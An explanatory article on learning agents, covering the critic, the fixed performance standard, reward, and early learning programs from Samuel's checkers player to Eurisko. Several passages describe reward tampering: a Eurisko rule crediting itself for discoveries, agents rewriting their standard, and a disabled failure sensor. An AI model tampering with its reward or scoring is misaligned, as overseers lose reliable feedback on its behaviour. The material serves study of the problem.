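# The critic and the fixed performance standard in learning agents

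## A learning agent and its parts

In artificial intelligence, a learning agent is a program or robot that gets better at its task through experience. It needs some measure of how well it is doing, which in the standard textbook design comes from a component called the critic. The critic compares the agent's behaviour with a performance standard and passes the result to the part of the agent that does the learning. The standard must be fixed and must lie outside the agent. This condition is almost trivial to meet for a program that plays draughts or chess, because the rules determine who has won and no move can change them. It is harder to meet when the agent can act on whatever judges it, such as the people who rate its answers or the code that scores its work. Researchers call interference with the process that produces the agent's reward "reward tampering". Discussions of the old design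 and this newer concern share a small set of terms, mostly from two textbooks, and several of these terms sound alike but mean different things.

### Agents, environments and percepts

Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot may have cameras as sensors and motors as actuators. A software agent receives keystrokes, files and network packets, and acts by writing files, sending packets and displaying information on a screen. In principle, the environment could be the whole universe, but *Artificial Intelligence A Modern Approach* (2020), the fourth edition of the textbook that includes the 2010 chapter, limits it to the part that affects what the agent perceives and is affected by its actions.

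A percept is what the agent receives through its sensors at one moment. Russell and Norvig's smallest example is a robotic vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. One of its percepts is "square A, dirty", and its actions are to move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. Its choice of action can depend only on its built-in knowledge and everything it has perceived so far. Without a location sensor, it can perceive only "dirty" or "clean". A cleaner that always moves left on "clean" will then stay stuck forever if it starts in A, because it can't distinguish a clean A from a clean B, which call for different actions.

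The word "agent" is a tool for analyzing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after someone types 2 + 2, but Russell and Norvig remark that this description would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

### The four parts

Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into four parts. The performance element takes in percepts and selects actions, which is all that an agent without learning does. The learning element uses feedback from the critic to change the performance element so that it does better in future. The problem generator suggests actions mainly for the information they yield. Without it, the performance element would keep repeating whatever looks best given what it knows, and the agent might never find anything better. Russell and Norvig compare these exploratory actions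 to Galileo dropping rocks from a tower in Pisa to find a better theory of motion, rather than for any value in the falling rocks themselves.

A learning agent needs a critic because its percepts show the results of its actions but not whether those results are good. For example, a chess program may receive a percept that amounts to "the opponent is in checkmate", but it needs a standard to determine that checkmate is a good result.

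The sensors send percepts to the performance element and the critic. The critic applies the performance standard, which comes from outside the agent, and sends feedback to the learning element. The learning element uses the knowledge in the performance element, makes changes to it, and sets learning goals for the problem generator. The problem generator suggests experiments to the performance element, which alone controls the actuators.

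Russell and Norvig (2010) illustrate these parts with an automated taxi. The taxi drives using the knowledge and procedures in its performance element. When it makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, other drivers swear at it. The critic observes this and informs the learning element, which forms a rule that the turn was a bad action and installs the rule in the performance element. The problem generator may also identify a behaviour that needs improvement and suggest an experiment, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces.

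The swearing reaches the taxi as sound, and it counts as evidence against the turn because of the performance standard. If the standard covered only journey time, the taxi could conclude from the same turn and the same angry drivers that the turn was good.

The agent can learn some things without the standard. If the taxi brakes on a wet road, it can compare the deceleration it expected with the deceleration it got, and correct its model of the road. Russell and Norvig add in their 2020 edition that improving such a model is almost always worthwhile, whatever the standard is. The agent needs information from the standard to learn what to do (a rule like the one about three-lane turns) or which outcomes to prefer.

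### Four terms for doing well

The textbooks use four different terms for how well an agent is doing, or ought to be doing. All four apply to the taxi.

| Term | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | The criterion the critic applies, which settles what counts as doing well | Swearing from other drivers counts against a manoeuvre |
| Performance measure | The designer's score for the sequence of environment states that the agent brings about | Credit for trips that are safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable |
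| Utility function | The agent's internal version of the performance measure, with which it compares possible outcomes | A stored formula that trades minutes saved against risk of collision |
| Reward | The number that tells a learning agent how well it is doing at a given step | −1 just after the three-lane turn |

The performance measure and the performance standard are the easiest to confuse. Russell and Norvig use the measure to define rationality: a rational agent picks the action that it can expect to score best on the measure, given its percepts and prior knowledge. They introduce the standard later to explain how an agent learns. An agent can do well on a performance measure without representing it. Suppose the designer of the two-square vacuum cleaner awards one point per clean square per time step, over 1,000 steps, and suppose that clean squares stay clean and moving carries no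 penalty. A program that sucks when its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square then does as well as any agent could expect to, yet nothing in it represents a clean floor as desirable. The measure is initially in the mind of the designer or the user. A course handout from Singapore, *CS3243, Solutions for Tutorial 1*, likewise assigns it to an outside observer.

Unlike the performance measure, a utility function is part of the agent. As long as the two agree, an agent that maximises its expected utility is also rational by the designer's criteria. If they disagree, the agent will still pursue its utility, and it can't detect the disagreement from its own calculation.

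Agreement doesn't help if the measure itself is bad. A designer might score the vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The best strategy under that measure is to clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again. Russell and Norvig advise scoring what one wants in the environment, here a clean floor, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave.

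### States, policies and sums of reward

The fourth term, reward, belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent finds out by trial which actions bring the most reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, stress that nobody tells the learner which actions to take. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* formalizes this by dividing time into steps. At step $t$, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and chooses an action, $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and is in a new state, $S_{t+1}$.

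An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It corresponds roughly to the performance element of the four-part design. The reward function determines the reward that follows from each state and action. Sutton and Barto count only what the agent can change at will as part of the agent. They therefore treat the computation of reward as external, even when it takes place inside a robot's casing, and they usually treat the robot's motors and sensors as external too.

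The whole arrangement is a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state and the next reward depend on the present state and action alone:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}$$

A state, in this sense, has to include everything about the past that affects the future. The percepts of the vacuum cleaner without a location sensor don't include all of that.

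Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the charge is low it can also go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The probability that searching on a low battery will run it flat is the same however the battery came to be low, which makes the example a Markov decision process.

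The robot's objective is to maximise reward over the long run, so the theory needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual choice is the discounted sum, also called the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, an endless series of rewards has a finite discounted sum, provided the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

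Suppose the robot searches three times in a row. It finds two cans, then one can, and then the battery runs flat. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the sum over these three steps is

$$2 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times (-3) = 2 + 0.9 - 2.43 = 0.47$$

If the robot had recharged at the second step and found two more cans at the third, the rewards would have been 2, 0 and 2, and the sum 3.62. Recharging is clearly better. But if $\gamma$ is 0.1, the run without recharging scores higher, at 2.07 against 2.02, because the flat battery comes two steps later and hardly counts. The office, the robot and the reward function are the same in both cases, so what an agent will do depends on how far ahead it counts rewards as well as on what earns them. This matters whenever an agent must give up something now for a larger reward later.

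A value function gives, for each state, the discounted sum that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy $\pi$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Reward is immediate, while value is the total reward an agent can expect over the long term. The robot gets no reward for going to the charger, but the trip may still be the right move because a robot with a full battery will probably collect more cans. The environment supplies rewards, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, for instance by averaging the total reward that followed each earlier visit to a state. Sutton and Barto call reward primary and value secondary because a value is only a prediction of rewards.

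### The other meaning of "critic"

Reinforcement learning also uses the term "critic", often for something different from the critic in the four-part design. Barto (2019) uses both senses in one article, *Reinforcement Learning*. He first treats the critic as the source of the reward signal, which is close to the textbook sense, and compares it to a film critic, who can pan a film without any concrete idea of what a better one would have looked like. Later he describes an "adaptive critic", which learns to predict reward that has not yet arrived.

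Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, had already drawn the two side by side. A fixed critic assigns a number, $r_t$, to the sensory input at each moment; in an animal, evolution has wired this in. An adaptive critic learns a prediction, $P_t$, of the discounted sum of the numbers still to come. The signal that trains the actor (the part that chooses actions) combines the two:

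$$\hat r_t = r_t + \gamma P_t - P_{t-1}$$

A positive signal from the critic means that things have gone better than the last prediction implied, and it makes the actor more likely to repeat what it has just done. A negative signal makes the actor less likely to repeat it. For example, an animal may have to reach for a morsel, pick it up and bring it to its mouth. At first, only the taste of the food at the end produces a positive signal. With repeated success, the predictions rise at earlier and earlier steps and the signal moves back with them, so that a good reach produces a positive signal well before the animal tastes anything.

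In actor-critic methods, "critic" commonly means only the agent's estimate of future reward. Calling this estimate the *learned critic* is less ambiguous, because it reserves "critic" for the part that judges behaviour against the performance standard. A learned critic can change all the time without breaching the requirement that the standard be fixed, because it is a set of predictions that the agent corrects against rewards from elsewhere. The requirement applies to whatever determines those rewards.

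## 1959 to 1983: early learning programs and the standards that judged them

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. The program learned without a reward, by comparing its score for one position with its score for the position a move later, so it was changing the main standard it learned from. Samuel saw that this could go wrong, and to prevent it he kept one part of the score fixed. Over the next 25 years, researchers also tried other standards, such as the result of a game, an expert's moves or a signal of failure, and some developed a general account of the component that applies the standard.

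### Scoring a position

Checkers is the American name for draughts. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and further when captures were pending. It then gave each position it had reached a score:

$$V = c_0\,p + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + \dots + c_{16} x_{16}$$

Here $p$ is the piece advantage, which compares the program's pieces with its opponent's and counts a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. Each $x$ measures some other difference between the two sides, such as how freely they can move, and each coefficient $c$ sets how much its term counts. The program worked backwards from these scores on the assumption that it would pick the highest-scoring move and its opponent the lowest. This produced a best move and a "backed-up" score for the current position.

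The program learned the coefficients $c_1$ to $c_{16}$, including their signs. It also chose which sixteen terms to use from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, regularly replacing the least useful one with another. It could not change the piece-advantage term. Samuel regarded the sign of that term as one of the instructions that define the task. If he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and practice would have made it better at losing them.

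### Learning from a deeper search

To improve its coefficients, the program needed a reliable measure of how well it was playing, but the only measure available during play was the score computed from those same coefficients. Samuel got around this by relying on the search. The further ahead a program looks, the less the quality of its scoring matters, because a crude count of pieces after a series of captures can be a better guide than a subtle assessment made before them.

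At each turn, the program therefore compared the score of its previous position with the backed-up score of its current one. Samuel called the difference delta:

$$\text{delta} = \text{backed-up score now} - \text{score of the previous position}$$

If delta was positive, the earlier score was probably too low, so the terms that had raised it needed more weight and the terms that had lowered it needed less. If delta was negative, the weights needed the opposite change.

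In a simplified example with two terms, the score is $4p + 2m$, where $p$ is the program's advantage in pieces and $m$ is its advantage in mobility. In some position the pieces are level and $m$ is 3, so the score is 6. Each side makes a move and the program searches again. The most likely line of play now ends with the program one piece down and $m$ at 1, which gives a backed-up score of $-4 + 2 = -2$, so delta is $-8$. The earlier position looked good because of mobility, so the mobility coefficient should fall. If it falls from 2 to 1, the two scores become 3 and $-3$, and the gap shrinks from 8 to 6.

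Samuel's own rule for changing the coefficients was less direct. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of delta, and set each coefficient in proportion to its correlation, rounded to a power of two. Sutton (1988) identified this procedure as the earliest and best-known use of temporal-difference learning, in which a program uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one.

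### How every position can get the same value

The procedure rewards agreement between earlier and later scores, even if the scores measure nothing useful. Samuel admitted in a footnote that his argument contained "a logical fallacy", because the program might keep only terms that never vary, such as the number of squares on the board.

Suppose the score is $s$, the number of playing squares, which is always 32. The program scores a position at 32, loses a piece, and scores the new position at 32. Delta is zero after this and every other move, so the program has nothing to correct. Its scores are consistent, but it can't use them to choose between moves.

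Samuel's remedy was the fixed piece-advantage term. If the score is $4p + s$, the same loss of a piece lowers it from 32 to 28, so Delta is now $-4$ and the program has to keep adjusting.

This makes the useless solution harder to reach, but does not rule it out. Suppose that one of the learned terms, or some combination of them, rises and falls with the piece advantage. Call it $q$. If the program gives $q$ a coefficient of $-4$, the score becomes

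$$4p - 4q + s = s$$

whenever $q$ equals $p$, and every position is worth 32 again. The fixed term is still there with its original coefficient, but the learned terms have cancelled its effect. How nearly this could happen in practice depended on how well Samuel's 38 terms could reproduce a count of the pieces. An unchangeable term within an otherwise changeable score is therefore weaker protection than a standard that the program has no way to offset.

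The fixed term was also only a proxy for winning. A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, which usually, but not always, coincides with having more pieces. Samuel tested for a win separately and left it out of the score. After 28 games, the program still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner, even though the program was ahead on pieces.

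Samuel had a related problem with a simpler version of the program, which learned by storing positions and their backed-up scores. With two kings against one, nearly every move led to another position stored as winning, so the program could keep making such moves without ever finishing the game. He solved this by shrinking the score slightly for every move of look-ahead, so that a near win scored higher than a distant one. The discount rate in reinforcement learning has much the same effect. Samuel reported that several early attempts at learning failed because they lacked this "sense of direction".

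### What happened in play

For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring formula after every move, while Beta kept the same one throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set the largest learned coefficient in Alpha's formula to zero and continued from there.

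The results of games thus gave the program a second standard. The rules of checkers determined the result if a game reached its end; otherwise a neutral part of the program determined who was ahead. But this standard was applied only once a game and could only trigger a copy or a reset. The detailed changes to the coefficients still came from delta.

In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its progress was erratic. It lost four of the first seven games, won eleven of the next fourteen, and then lost five of the last seven. At least 20 different terms had the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them regained that position with their signs reversed. People who played the program during the third quarter of the series found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player.

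One cause of the instability was bad play by the opponent. If the opponent blundered, the program's position improved and delta was positive, so the program gave credit to whatever terms had favoured its earlier position, even though the improvement came from the blunder. Samuel therefore made smaller changes when delta was positive than when it was negative.

Another cause was that the program tended to credit the position from which it could make a spectacular capture, rather than the quieter moves that had prepared the capture. This is an instance of the credit assignment problem, in which a learner has to work out which of many decisions deserve credit or blame for a result. Samuel let the program remember earlier positions until delta was large enough to matter, and then correct the score of the earliest one. He acknowledged that this could push credit too far back.

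With these and other changes, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six in a second series of 28. The two series aren't strictly comparable because Samuel had made it harder for Beta to take over Alpha's score, and a programming error stopped Beta from doing so at all for part of the second series.

The program clearly got better, so it can't have settled permanently into valuing every position alike. It is less clear how much the fixed term contributed. Samuel explained the resets by comparing learning to a search for the highest peak in a landscape, where the program could get stuck on a lower one. Another possibility is that Alpha's scores had become consistent with one another but lost their connection with winning. Setting the largest coefficient to zero would help in either case, and the game results don't distinguish between them. Samuel did consider something like the second possibility.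 He made Beta wait for a majority of wins before adopting Alpha's score because Alpha could gain an early advantage and still win even if its score then degenerated.

### Master games as a standard

Eight years later, Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the earlier methods had improved the program's play "in spite of the absence of absolute standards". But learning by adjusting the score had soon reached a plateau, which Samuel blamed on the list of terms people had drawn up. Adding more terms didn't necessarily help. Using 15 terms, the program played six games against R. W. Nealey, the US blind checkers champion, and got five draws and a loss. Samuel then had it replay its six worst moves. With 20 terms it did no better, but with only 10 it clearly improved on two of the moves, apparently because several weak terms had together outweighed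 a better one.

Samuel also turned to a standard from outside the program. He had about 250,000 positions from games between masters prepared for the computer, so that the program could compare its own ranking of the possible moves with the move that a master had made. In 1959, he had already used such a comparison to test the program, though not yet to train it. For each set of coefficients, he calculated

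$$C = \frac{L - H}{L + H}$$

where $L$ is the number of legal moves that the program ranked below the master's moves and $H$ is the number it ranked above them. If the program put six alternatives below the master's move and two above it, $C$ would be 0.5. The worst set of coefficients that Samuel tried in those early tests scored 0.2, and the one he adopted scored about 0.6.

A program can't satisfy this standard by valuing all positions alike, because it then has no ranking to match the master's. It also can't alter the games. The standard is limited, however, because it counts the master's move as correct even if a better one was available. It also gives the program the masters' moves without the reasons for them.

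Samuel came to think the missing explanation mattered a great deal. The program had a good outside standard, but in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that it had been forced to credit or blame all its terms more or less indiscriminately. The average direction of change was right, but he called the improvement more "a triumph of brute speed" than evidence of merit in the method. He was also disappointed by a newer scoring scheme, which replaced the simple sum with tables of combined features. Even players below master level found its weaknesses and led the program into positions it played very badly.

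### Learning blackjack from wins and losses

In *Punish/Reward* (1973), Widrow, Gupta and Maitra used the word "critic" for a source of feedback much less informative than a master's move. Their program learned to play blackjack, a card game in which a player repeatedly decides whether to take another card, without being given its rules or object. The program's only feedback was whether it had won or lost each game.

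The program was an adaptive threshold element, which adds up weighted inputs and makes one decision if the total is above a threshold and the other if it is below. A teacher could train such a device by supplying the right decision each time. Widrow and colleagues replaced the teacher with a simple rule. After a win, the program adjusted its weights as though every decision it had made in the game had been right. After a loss, it adjusted them as though the opposite decisions had been right. If $a$ is a decision, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and $r$ is $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, then the response that the program learns to give is

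$$d = r \times a$$

Suppose the program takes a card on a total of 12, reaches 19, stops and wins. The rule reinforces both decisions. If the dealer reaches 20 instead, the rule penalizes both decisions, although stopping at 19 was sensible. A single game can therefore mislead the program, and the method relies on good decisions appearing more often in winning games than in losing ones. With this crude form of credit assignment, the program learned to play almost as well as the optimal strategy that the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out.

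The standard here was the result of the game, which the program could influence only by playing. The result was also its only information about the goal of the game. If someone had swapped the signals for winning and losing, the program would have learned to lose, just as Samuel's program would have learned to give away its pieces.

### The critic and the world model

*Models of Learning Systems* (Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues, 1978) proposed a general model that covered learning programs from artificial intelligence, pattern recognition and control engineering. The model includes a performance element, a critic and a learning element, and Russell and Norvig's later design keeps all three under the same names. It also has an "instance selector", which picks the examples the system learns from, and a "blackboard", a shared store of information that lets the parts communicate.

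The critic always evaluates behaviour against a standard. It may also localise an error, by finding the part of the system responsible, and recommend a repair. The learning element then makes the change. For example, a critic might identify a rule as too general, and the learning element would determine how to rewrite it. Buchanan and colleagues admitted that the line between the critic's job and the learning element's was partly a matter of convention.

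The performance standard belongs to a sixth component, the "world model", which contains all the system's assumptions, such as the rules of a game, the form in which it stores what it learns, and the evaluation function that the critic applies. The system can change the contents of the blackboard but not the world model.

In the 1978 paper, this is mainly a description of how learning programs work. A learning system needs some fixed assumptions to learn anything, and the world model holds them. Buchanan and colleagues did not present it as a defence against programs that might tamper with their standards. They even wanted designers to state the world model's contents explicitly, to make them easier to change during development. They also cited the control theorist Yakov Tsypkin, who considered learning without a teacher something of an illusion, because a designer has always decided beforehand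 what counts as good performance.

A fixed standard may still be wrong, and the model allows for revision from above. A designer who watches a program learn, finds fault with the result and changes the program's assumptions is acting as a critic and learning element. A second learning system could do this instead, with the whole first system as its performance element. It could change the first system's world model, while its own stayed fixed. A third system could do the same to the second, and the human designer is the final critic above the highest layer.

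Buchanan and colleagues described the version of Samuel's program that learned from master games as having two layers. The lower layer adjusts the coefficients of a set of terms, which it cannot change, so that the master's move ranks highest. The upper layer evaluates how well the lower layer learns with those terms and replaces any useless terms.

"Fixed" in this model therefore means that the standard is fixed for the system learning from it. Another system may change the standard, provided that system is judged by a standard of its own. The model doesn't explain how to stop a lower layer from influencing the layer above, even though information passes upwards when the upper layer judges the lower one's performance. Programs at the time had at most a rudimentary version of these layers, so this was not yet a practical problem.

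### Where a critic gets its standard

The appendix to the 1978 paper goes through several existing programs part by part. Their critics compared quite different things:

| Program | What the critic compares | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pattern classifier | The program's output with the known correct output | The difference between them |
| Samuel's program, learning from master games | The program's ranking of moves with the master's choice | That the master's move should rank first |
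| Waterman's poker player, learning from an expert | The program's bet with the view of a human or programmed expert | The right bet and the features of the game that determine it |
| Waterman's poker player, learning from play | The program's bet with a conclusion drawn from the opponent's next action | The right bet, with the relevant features taken from a built-in table |
| Meta-DENDRAL | A rule's predictions with measurements of known molecules | Whether the rule is too general, too specific or acceptable, and which conditions to add or remove |

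Meta-DENDRAL learned rules that predict how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer, an instrument chemists use to identify compounds. The program could not influence the measurements, because they came from real instruments. But the measurements were noisy, and there was no single correct set of rules to find.

In *The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems* (1981), Thomas Dietterich and Bruce Buchanan returned to the critic's three tasks and sorted standards by where they come from. A critic may get its standard from a source of knowledge outside the program, from knowledge inside it, or from a deeper search. Waterman's expert is an outside source, and the original version of Samuel's program relied on search.

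The version of Waterman's poker player that learned from play doesn't fit neatly under either outside or inside knowledge. Waterman gave it fixed rules for working out what the right bet would have been, but applying them required information about what the opponent did next, which depended partly on the program's own bet. So a program that can't change its standard may still be able to affect the information the critic applies it to.

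A standard can also be inside the program, even though the program can't change it. In one method of industrial control, a controller learns to make a machine behave like a reference model, which may be a real machine in the environment or a set of equations inside the critic. Either can serve as the standard for learning, as long as the controller can't improve its results by changing the reference.

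Even a fixed standard can produce wrong feedback, so the learning element has to allow for errors. Buchanan and colleagues noted that a program that adopts every correction exactly as the critic gives it will learn quickly if the critic is reliable, but may pick up a false assumption it can never get rid of if the critic is not. A program that makes smaller changes is less vulnerable but needs more examples.

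### The learned critic of 1983

A blackjack player learns the result within a few decisions, but many other tasks involve a long series of actions before any result is known. In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson tackled a task of this kind, in which a program has to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a short track. The pole is attached to the cart by a hinge. The program receives a failure signal when the pole falls too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. Until then, it gets no information about whether its pushes are good or bad.

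They solved the problem by having one part of the program learn to predict failure and using its predictions as feedback for the part that chose the pushes. The predicting part was the original form of the learned critic. According to Barto, the learning rule came from Sutton, who was then developing it for his doctoral dissertation. The line of work began with physiologist A. Harry Klopf's idea about how single neurons might learn from sequences of events. Samuel's checkers program was an earlier precursor.

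The prediction $P_t$ is a weighted sum of features of the current situation. The signal that trains the program is the one that Barto's later article also uses, $\hat r_t = r_t + \gamma P_t - P_{t-1}$, where $r_t$ is $-1$ on failure and 0 otherwise. Both parts of the program learn from it:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \beta\,\hat r_t\,\bar x_i \qquad\qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,\hat r_t\,e_i$$

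The weights $w_i$ produce the prediction and the weights $\theta_i$ determine the push, while $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the speed of learning. The quantity $\bar x_i$ is a fading record of how recently feature $i$ was present, and $e_i$ is a similar record that also accounts for which way the program pushed at the time. These records handle credit assignment, because a new signal changes the weights for recent situations and pushes, and changes the weights for the latest ones most.

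Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.95 and that the prediction in the present situation is $-0.5$. The program pushes left, and the pole tilts into a position where the prediction is $-0.8$. Nothing has failed yet, so $r_t$ is 0, but the training signal is

$$0 + 0.95 \times (-0.8) - (-0.5) = -0.26$$

and the program becomes less likely to push left in that situation. If the pole then falls, there is nothing further to predict, and the signal is $-1 + 0 - (-0.8) = -0.2$. Most of the blame has already gone to the earlier push that made the fall likely. Barto described the general effect as allowing a short-sighted learner to pursue a long-term goal: it responds only to the immediate signal, and the prediction brings the future into that signal.

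The part that chooses the pushes learns to make this signal as high as possible, while the learned critic adjusts its predictions to bring the same signal to zero. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later showed how a learning rule of this kind is related to dynamic programming, a mathematical method for making decisions with delayed consequences, given an accurate model of the system.

The learned critic resembles Samuel's score in that it corrects earlier estimates by later ones. It could therefore seem open to the same fault, but a short calculation shows that it isn't. Suppose that the critic makes the same prediction, $c$, in every situation. During ordinary balancing, the training signal is then

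$$0 + \gamma c - c = (\gamma - 1)\,c$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, this is zero only if $c$ is zero. At the moment of failure the signal is $-1 - c$, which is zero only if $c$ is $-1$. No single value of $c$ satisfies both conditions, so a critic that gives everything the same value will keep receiving corrections as long as the program sometimes fails.

In Samuel's checkers program, the fixed piece-advantage term was added to the learned terms, which could offset it. Here the failure signal enters separately, after the critic has made its prediction, so no choice of weights can cancel it. This protection lasts only as long as the signal is sound. The simulated cart gave the program no way to switch off the sensor that detects a fall. With the sensor off, $r_t$ would always be 0, a prediction of zero everywhere would be perfectly consistent, and the program would have no reason to keep the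 pole up.

### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could interfere with its own scoring. Lenat meant it to discover new concepts and new rules of thumb, including rules for finding more rules. Each rule had a numerical worth that rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery, and the program relied more on rules with higher worth.

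In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported that one of the first rules the program created quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and that he could not at first see why. Whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko used that list to assign credit, and its rules could write to it.

The program produced many rules and kept those that scored well, so a rule that raised its own score would survive whether or not it was useful. It could do this without any understanding of the scoring system. This is a single anecdote, but an early and clear case of what researchers now call reward tampering. Lenat's standard, that rules should lead to valuable discoveries, had not changed, but the rule had falsified the record the program used to calculate whether they did.

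Lenat found this kind of behaviour hard to prevent because the rules could change the program's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

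## 1995 to 2020: the textbook requirement and reward as a percept

Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code after he saw one of its rules take credit for discoveries it had not made. Russell and Norvig argue more generally in their textbook that a learning agent should not be able to change its performance standard, because it could then make the standard fit whatever it already does. Their design prevents the agent from changing the standard, but the critic and the sensors are parts of the agent, and it may be able to change those.

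### Why a percept is not enough

A learning agent needs a performance standard because its percepts don't show whether a result is good. The 2010 edition of *Intelligent Agents* uses checkmate as its example. A program meant to win should count checkmating its opponent as a success, but a program meant to give beginners a long, even game should count the same position as a failure if it comes on move 12. Both programs perceive the same thing, so the difference must come from outside their percepts.

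Adding praise to the percept would not solve the problem. If the program also received the words "well done", or the number 1, it would still need a rule for treating those words or higher numbers as better. A programmer could just as easily build in the opposite rule, and the program would then learn to avoid praise. However much information the percept contains, the program needs a way of grading it that does not come from the percept.

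Russell and Norvig's reason for not letting the agent supply this rule is that "the agent must not modify it to fit its own behavior". A chess program that loses nine games out of ten could get better feedback by learning to play well, which is difficult, or by counting losses as successes, which would take one change to the standard. A learning procedure that keeps whatever improves the feedback would keep that change as readily as it would keep better play. Once losses count as successes, the feedback is no longer useful because it doesn't favour good moves over bad ones.

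An agent with access to its standard might not change it. The chess program would reject the proposed change if it evaluated it by its present standard, under which losing is bad, but would accept it if it considered only the feedback it would receive afterwards. If the program cannot modify its standard, there is no need to know which it would do.

Russell and Norvig discuss the human version of the problem, "sour grapes", in connection with the performance measure rather than the critic. If an agent's opinion of its own performance defined success, the agent could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself. People do something similar when they fail to win a Nobel Prize and come to believe they never really wanted one. Russell and Norvig therefore define the performance measure over states of the environment rather than states of the agent, so a vacuum cleaner is judged by whether the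 floor is clean, whatever it believes.

That definition determines what counts as success, but a learning agent doesn't receive the performance measure directly, only feedback that the critic works out from percepts. If something covers the vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor, the floor stays dirty and the performance measure stays low, but the critic may still give positive feedback, and the cleaner will learn from it.

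### Four editions

The 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes four kinds of agent: one that reacts to its current percept, one that also keeps track of the world, one that pursues goals and one that maximises utility. None of them is a learning agent, and the chapter leaves learning to later parts of the book. But Russell and Norvig already argue that "we as outside observers" must set the standard for judging an agent's performance. They object to asking the agent how happy it is with its own performance, because some agents couldn't answer and others would delude themselves.

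The 1995 chapter also includes a simulator that puts this into practice. At each step, it gives every agent a percept, collects the agent's action and updates the environment. One version also scores each agent and keeps the scores in the simulator, so an agent can affect its score only by acting on the environment.

Such an agent can't learn from its score either, because it never receives the score. A learning agent needs some information about how well it is doing, so the designer has to connect the part that judges the agent to the part that learns. That connection also gives the agent something to interfere with, which it didn't have in the 1995 simulator.

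By its second edition, in 2003, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* had a section on learning agents in the same chapter. The 2010 edition has the argument about checkmate and the fixed standard in that section. The surrounding discussion of performance also changed between 1995 and 2010:

| Subject | 1995 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Sour grapes | *Saying* that one did not really want something after failing to get it | *Believing* that one did not really want it |
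| Scoring a vacuum cleaner by the dirt it collects | A "plausible" measure, with a footnote warning that a clever agent might bring in dirt each morning | A cautionary example in the main text, with advice to score what one wants in the environment |
| A safe, fast and legal taxi trip | Listed under the agent's "goals" | Listed under the performance measure |

The first change makes the comparison with a learning agent closer. A person who believes they didn't want the prize has changed the preference that guides their effort, much as an agent would by rewriting its standard, whereas a person who only says so may still try to win it next year. The third change is mostly in labelling, because a 1995 footnote already explained that the agent did not have to represent these goals internally.

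The 2020 edition of *Intelligent Agents* keeps the fixed standard and adds that human choices can provide information about human preferences, in the section on learning agents. Elsewhere, it allows that the performance measure may be unknown, either because the designer isn't sure how to write it down or because nobody knows in advance who the user will be.

This addition complicates the meaning of "fixed". If a taxi offers a passenger a motorway or a slower coast road and she chooses the coast road three times, she may like the view or she may dislike motorways. The taxi can revise its estimate of her preferences as it learns more, but its aim should still be to serve them.

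Here the designer can no longer write the standard down once and protect it. The designer can fix the aim, and perhaps how the taxi draws conclusions from passengers' choices, but the taxi has to be free to change its estimate of what passengers want. It could then wrongly conclude that they want whatever it already does. Evidence might correct this mistake, but the taxi affects the evidence. For example, if it stops offering the coast road, it can't learn from passengers' choices that some of them prefer that route.

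### Reward as part of the percept

Russell and Norvig describe the standard as identifying part of the percept as a reward or penalty. In their example from *Intelligent Agents*, a taxi gets no tips from passengers it has shaken up badly. The taxi detects the missing tip through its sensors, just as it detects the colour of a traffic light. The two differ only because, under the standard, the missing tip counts against the taxi's performance.

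Written as a formula, if $o_t$ is the percept at step $t$ and $u$ is the standard, the reward is

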